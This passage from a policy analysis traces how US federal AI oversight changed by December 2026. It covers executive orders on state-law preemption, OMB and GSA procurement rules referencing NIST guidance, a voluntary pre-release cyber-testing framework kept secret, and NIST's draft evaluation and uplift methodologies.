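| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Secretary | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows | 11 March 2026 |
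| Federal Trade Commission chairman | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission chairman | Begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a bill to override conflicting state laws | None |

The order does not cancel any state law. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override, or "preempt", state law, so the state laws remain valid unless a court or Congress decides otherwise. The order also directed the White House advisers to leave some subjects out of their bill, including child safety and states' own use of AI.

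The strongest argument for a single national standard is the cost of complying with many different ones. California and New York have reduced that cost for the most capable models by using nearly identical definitions and duties. Their reporting deadlines still differ, and New York also has extra filing requirements and fees. The argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary employers and lenders that may operate in many states.

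Trump's order threatens some of the four states' laws more than others. Texas requires proof of intent to discriminate, so his complaint about unequal effects hardly applies to its law. The California and New York laws are more vulnerable because they require disclosure, and the order targets laws that compel developers to publish information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both laws could conflict with the federal effort.

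Colorado has provided the main test so far. The US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's first AI law, according to Enterprise DNA, a data training company. The April order blocked enforcement without finally deciding whether federal law overrides state AI laws, and LawFuel still described that question as open after the law was repealed. The case did add to the pressure on a law that already had many critics in Colorado. The repeal also removed the law's reference to NIST's framework.

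In a message filed with the signed bill, the governor of Texas told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules. Texas would then probably stop enforcing HB 149, so companies would no longer need the defence that refers to the Generative AI Profile, and following the profile would again be purely voluntary there.

If a national reporting standard were at least as strict as California's and New York's incident rules, both states could designate it and let developers follow it, without litigation. If it were weaker, federal officials would have to show that it preempted the state rules.

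## Federal procurement and company practice

Federal contracts can give NIST's guidance more force than the Texas defence does, because a supplier has to meet the terms it signs. In 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) drew on several NIST documents in its rules for how agencies use and buy AI. The rules that replaced them in April 2025 do not mention NIST. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, referred to the AI Risk Management Framework in a draft contract clause but named none of the documents NIST wrote under the 2023 order.

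### The 2024 memoranda

OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) on 28 March 2024, 150 days after Biden signed the order. The memo gave agencies until 1 December to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply unless they had an extension or a waiver.

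OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to adopt practices from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to include "relevant NIST standards" under sections 4.1(a) and 10.1(d) of the order in contracts for generative AI. But NIST had not yet published any standards under those sections. It released the first drafts of the Generative AI Profile and the secure development profile a month later, and apparently never released the tools for agencies under section 10.1(d).

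OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, dated 24 September 2024, set more specific rules for purchasing. Some of its most detailed terms covered generative AI that an agency buys for general use, such as an office chatbot. The supplier had to document its tests, its red-teaming results and what it had done about any problems. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for results on nine of the Generative AI Profile's twelve risks, including weapons information, false statements, privacy and copyright. The nine did not include information integrity, the supply chain or environmental impacts, though the memorandum covered environmental impacts elsewhere.

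OMB took the nine risks from the April draft of the profile, even though NIST had published the final version two months earlier. Its list includes "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", a category NIST had since renamed, so a supplier working from the final text would have reported hateful content under a different heading. Agencies could also demand test results in categories, some of which participants in NIST's unpublished red-teaming exercise found too vague a month later.

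Agencies could also accept the AI Safety Institute's test reports as part of a supplier's evidence. The two reports the institute published in 2024 would have helped with perhaps two of the nine risks and contained little about privacy or copyright. OMB told agencies to require further documentation where appropriate.

Other NIST work had smaller roles. Suppliers of general-use systems had to mark realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, for example with watermarks or signed metadata, and OMB referred agencies to NIST's draft report on synthetic content for a survey of the methods. Labelling became a contract term before NIST had finished describing how well it works. OMB mentioned the secure development profile only in a footnote, as an example of guidance that agencies might adapt.

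### Eleven days in force

New contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to follow the purchasing rules by 1 December 2024. The rules covered most other AI contracts, probably including those for most office chatbots, only if the agency invited offers or renewed an existing contract on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025.

This rule was the strongest federal use of the Generative AI Profile, but it had so little time to take effect that few ordinary contracts can have included the nine risk categories because of it. Some agencies may have adopted the terms early. The replacement also had a 180-day delay, which ended on 30 September, so for almost six months neither set of purchasing rules applied to most new AI contracts.

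### The 2025 replacements

OMB issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers agencies' use of AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers their purchases of it.

OMB kept much of the substance. It merged the categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact AI". Agencies still have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and offer appeals where appropriate. They had a year to document that they were doing so. OMB dropped the separate duties to check whether performance differs between demographic groups and to let people choose a human instead of the AI where practicable.

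On purchasing, contracts must still let an agency test a system regularly, using data that the supplier should not be able to see. They must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one supplier. The references to NIST disappeared, as this comparison shows:

| NIST document or work | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda | GSA's draft clause, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended source of practices | Not mentioned | Suppliers' documentation must be consistent with it |
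| Generative AI Profile | Source of nine risks for test reports | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Secure development profile | Cited as an example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic content report | Draft cited as a survey of methods | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Safety Institute's tests | Accepted as partial evidence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NIST's tests of facial recognition | Suppliers to take part where practicable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

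The rescission did not require OMB to drop all of these, since the AI Risk Management Framework and the facial recognition tests did not depend on the 2023 order. OMB gives no reason for the omissions, but it told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and may have seen long lists of outside guidance as an example. The administration kept supporting some of NIST's other work, and two months later Executive Order 14306 directed NIST to update its software security framework.

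The 2025 memoranda do not stop agencies from using NIST's documents. The loss of the 2024 rules matters most to officials who know little about AI. If a department wanted a chatbot for 20,000 staff, the 2024 rules would have given the official a list of risks to ask about and a right to the supplier's red-teaming results. Under the 2025 rules, the department must test the chatbot itself as far as practicable, and the contract must describe the supplier's testing procedures, but the official has to decide which dangers the tests should cover. A department that considers only accuracy could buy a chatbot without asking whether it gives dangerous chemical advice.

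OMB planned to fill some of this gap with "playbooks" for particular kinds of AI, including generative AI. It also told GSA to create, by 20 October 2025, an online collection of purchasing tools that might include standard contract clauses. Only federal agencies can access it, so outsiders cannot check whether any clauses in it use NIST's guidance.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA released the first draft of its own AI clause in March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a supplier to provide, on request, documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". The supplier could have used existing commercial documents if they were sufficient. The framework sets no passing standard, so a supplier could have argued that almost any careful account of its system was consistent with it.

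GSA's draft would have required suppliers to follow its "unbiased AI principles", which call for truthful and politically neutral answers. If an agency ended a contract because a supplier had failed to comply, the supplier would have had to pay the reasonable costs of shutting the system down. The draft set no such charge for ignoring NIST's framework.

The principles also barred suppliers from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", while the framework still had a category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier could have satisfied both, because the principles apply to a system's answers and the category to the people who manage its risks. But it would have had to follow a framework that the White House had already told NIST to change.

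Another term conflicted more directly with NIST's advice. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse" a government request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The Generative AI Profile recommends deciding which queries a system should refuse, and refusals are a common safeguard against misuse. If a chatbot declined to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the supplier might have had to show that something other than its own policy required the refusal. In 2024 OMB had told agencies to consider contract terms under which systems would refuse requests for prohibited outputs.

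GSA's draft revived a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, but for a narrower set of events. OMB had wanted suppliers of AI that affected rights or safety to disclose serious malfunctions, which could have included a system wrongly cutting off someone's benefits. GSA instead used the federal definition of an information security incident. Anthropic and Microsoft considered that kind of definition a poor fit for AI agents.

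Industry objected strongly to the draft, and GSA published a narrower version in June. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the revision covers only large language models that process government data and exempts models inside common commercial products, such as word processors. GSA also removed the phrase about diversity. A supplier would owe shutdown costs only if it failed to fix a problem after written notice.

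The June version uses NIST's framework in a more practical way, to define four roles in the supply chain:

- The developer designs or trains the model, or makes it available.
- The system operator hosts and runs it.
- The system integrator adapts it to a particular use.
- The service provider delivers the finished product to the government.

Each role has its own clause, which the main contractor must pass on to the companies that fill that role. This goes further than the secure development profile, in which NIST left producers and buyers to divide the tasks themselves. In the earlier example of a program that drafts replies about benefits, the company that adapts and sells the program would be both integrator and service provider, and a cloud company might be the operator. The developer of the downloaded model would again be hard to bind.

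GSA issued the clause before formal rulemaking, as Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause included some changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on 19 October, according to Robles in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026). By early December, agencies had been able to use it for less than seven weeks, which was too short a time to judge its effect on suppliers.

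### What companies' references to NIST can show

A contract clause shows what an agency asks for, and a company may mention NIST without having changed its practices. Some organisations cited the secure development profile in their responses to NIST's 2026 inquiry on AI agents, but this shows only that they knew the document. They also had a reason to mention it, because NIST published it.

A claim of alignment is a little more informative, but how much more depends on the document. Two companies could truthfully say they use the Generative AI Profile even if they had no practices in common, because each can choose which actions to take. Claims about following the secure development profile are easier to check. If a company says it stores model weights apart from training data, as task PS.1.3 recommends, an auditor can inspect the storage and see who has access.

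The influence of the misuse-risk guidelines is even harder to trace. Leading developers had their own safety frameworks before the AI Safety Institute published its second draft in January 2025. If a company's framework calls for capability tests and protection of model weights, as the draft does, the institute may have borrowed these ideas from industry. If a company later added an unusual practice from the draft, such as regularly comparing the predicted and actual impact of its earlier models, that would be better evidence of influence.

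Even a change made after January 2025 might have come from the EU Code of Practice, which covers many of the same topics, rather than from NIST.

Government agencies must publish more about their own practice. Under M-25-21, each agency that uses AI must post a compliance plan every two years until 2036, and most must publish an annual list of their AI uses. These documents could show which agencies kept NIST's guidance after OMB stopped recommending it, but not whether the guidance made a system safer. An auditor would need suppliers' test records to determine that, and GSA's March draft would have barred the government from disclosing confidential records unless a law required it.

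## The return of pre-release testing in 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration wanted to examine powerful models before their developers released them. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary system of early access. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and consult NIST, among others.

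### The order of 2 June

In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the three lead agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. They had to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

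- ask whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, on both tasks. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting a shorter list of officials that excludes NIST.

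The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release. Suppose the developer of Model B, the imagined model with advanced hacking skills, plans to give it to vetted security firms on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The government's access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so the developer could offer only a week. The order does not specify what happens if a developer skips the trusted partners and releases a model directly to the public.

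The partners matter because most of the order concerns cyber defence. In section 2, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with other agencies and industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The AI Safety Institute had suggested a similar head start for defenders in its January 2025 draft, though the idea may not have come from there.

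The cyber capability threshold also differs from the 2023 order's reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. A developer cannot stay below the new threshold by training a capable model efficiently, and has to ask the government whether a model exceeds the secret limit. The new threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model if it was poor at cyberattacks.

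Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but the clause does not ban licences. Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them within weeks.

### The shelved draft and the unpublished framework

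Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but postponed the ceremony hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 21 May he explained that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China and other countries (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary by the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. It is less clear when the 90 days became 30. An editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls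 the signed order "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so officials may have shortened the period before the cancelled ceremony or immediately after it.

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, met officials to review it. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details (高, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026). The framework may therefore have been ready to show to industry but not yet final.

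Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The text was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could read it. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

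*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models. Two people at the August meeting told 高's outlet that the exemption applied for the time being. It does limited harm while the AI models most capable of hacking are closed. If an open model reached the same level, however, the government would have no early look at a release that the developer could not reverse.

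### Pressure behind the voluntary system

Developers had reasons to cooperate that do not appear in section 3. In mid-June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that had proposed the reporting rule in 2024, sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. 高's account is the source for both episodes.

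Jessica Ji, an analyst at the technology policy centre CSET, calls the result a "soft compliance system" in the same article. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's exports. They wanted Congress to replace changing instructions with public rules.

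Both episodes happened before the agencies finished the framework. The framework might since have made such interventions rarer or more predictable, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know what it commits the government to do after a worrying test.

### NIST's guidance on evaluation

Early in 2026 NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and took public comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for making such tests valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge". The 2023 order had told NIST to launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, so this draft is one of the closest continuations of that work.

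A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of the results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's work on the subject separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 hacking questions correctly, its accuracy on that set is 80%. As an estimate for all similar questions, 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, so the true figure could easily be between 72% and 88%. NIST also discusses a family of statistical models that can measure this uncertainty more precisely and give information about the questions themselves, but they work well only if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

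On 7 August NIST released a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered AI 200-2, for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises. A hospital and a bank would therefore end up with different tests. That suits organisations that deploy AI, but it gives developers of very capable models no common standard to meet.

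The newest draft, SP 2400-801, deals with uplift, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Unlike benchmarks, which test a model alone, uplift studies measure what people can do with it. In a simple version, researchers give two groups of people the same task and let only one group use the AI system.

Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory planning task with a model and 12 succeed, while 6 of another 20 succeed with only a web search. The estimated uplift is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) = 0.15, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or almost 60 points. Larger groups would narrow the range but cost more, and few people have the right background. The uplift would also look smaller if the second group used last year's model instead of a web search, even if the new model was just as dangerous.

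Agreed methods would help with these problems, but a good measurement does not determine how much uplift is too much. The AI Safety Institute's first draft had at least asked developers to decide that.

In October NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and evaluate models.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

NIST's latest titles use "SI" because of an order Trump signed on 29 September. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. The change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but does not alter existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

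The order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains, so even a modest program that recommends products can count as "super intelligence" in federal usage. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose an updated definition to Congress.

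CAISI became CAISSI, with almost the same tasks as before. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

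CAISSI therefore covers a broader subject than the NSA's test but does not lead classified work. Its influence had probably shrunk before its name changed. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, said a June White House directive "defangs" the centre, which had become the government's main AI testing unit. The centre still assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

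In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them runs the Commerce Department or NIST.

### The 2023 functions in December 2026

| Function | Under the 2023 order | Position in December 2026 | Who runs it now | How public it is |
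| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Compulsory reports on training, model weights and red-team results | No federal successor. Developers may ask whether a model is covered | The Treasury, NSA and CISA | Secret |
| Red-teaming | Guidelines for developers, with procedures | No procedure. NIST's drafts cover other kinds of evaluation | NIST | Public |
| Misuse guidance | Guidelines on the safety of dual-use foundation models | January 2025 draft unfinished, new draft on uplift | NIST | Public |
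| Testing access | Not in the order, but in voluntary agreements from August 2024 | Voluntary early access for cyber tests, plus agreements with the Commerce Department | NSA, CISA and the Treasury for the framework, CAISSI for unclassified tests | Framework and cyber tests secret, some of the centre's assessments public |

Testing access is the only one of these functions that clearly became stronger. In 2023 Biden did not ask companies to hand over models, and the AI Safety Institute arranged access through its own agreements. Trump wrote early access into an executive order and gave it to agencies that can handle classified information. Those agencies can test a model against real military or infrastructure weaknesses that a public laboratory like NIST could not easily use.

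The largest loss is in reporting to the government. The rule proposed in 2024 would have given the government up to six months' notice of the largest training runs. As of December 2026, no federal rule of this kind exists. A developer that thinks its model may be covered can approach the government or wait to be approached. Officials therefore depend on developers coming forward, or on what they learn by other means.

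The 2023 order was meant to give developers red-teaming procedures they could use themselves. The government's new test is classified, though agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That helps a company whose model they have tested, but a start-up that wants to check its own model before release cannot copy the test, and NIST has no red-teaming procedure to offer it.

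Companies have promised to fill part of the gap themselves. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Outside audits could improve on the second draft of the misuse-risk guidelines, which had made independence optional for red teams, but their value depends on who chooses the auditors and who sees the results.

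### Continuity, or a narrower and more secret system

Less than 18 months after the rescission, the government is again asking to examine frontier models before release, and the 2024 testing agreements provided a working example of how to do it. The continuity with Biden's policy is mainly in the aim and the reliance on voluntary cooperation. The White House presents the June order as a break with that policy, and the order's first section credits Trump with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration.

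Some observers think the new system is stricter in practice than the old one. Conner's title calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system", and heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes developers as "voluntold". The treatment of Anthropic in June supports this view, because the 2023 order never let the government take a model off the market for failing a test. However, the export-control directive did not rest on section 3, so it is better evidence of the administration's readiness to use other laws than of how the framework itself works.

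Others object that the system covers too little. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that lending, hiring and health care fall outside the June order, although algorithms in these fields have produced unequal results for different groups. The 2023 order covered such harms as well as weapons. The Generative AI Profile still does, but the June order does not build on it.

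People who rarely agree about regulation have criticized the framework's secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) attacked a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria, participating companies and trusted partners were not disclosed. According to an account published by the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry's power, the leaked details leave many central safety concerns unaddressed. A coalition of left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for replacing "institutional faith" with verifiable evidence.

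The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to pass published tests and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. That reason does not extend to the rules about who takes part, how long a review lasts, how the government chooses trusted partners or what follows a bad result. NIST published two full drafts on managing misuse without revealing how to make weapons, and outside experts found faults that the AI Safety Institute could then try to correct. The government has received comments on the framework only from the companies it invited.

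Those companies want different things from a permanent system. According to 高, Anthropic favours compulsory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. Google proposes that an independent body verify voluntary audits, with industry support and federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models, which the exemption already spares them.

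Secrecy may also affect testing abroad. The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and published their findings. Conner asks whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British team that could once test a model before its American release might have to wait until afterward.
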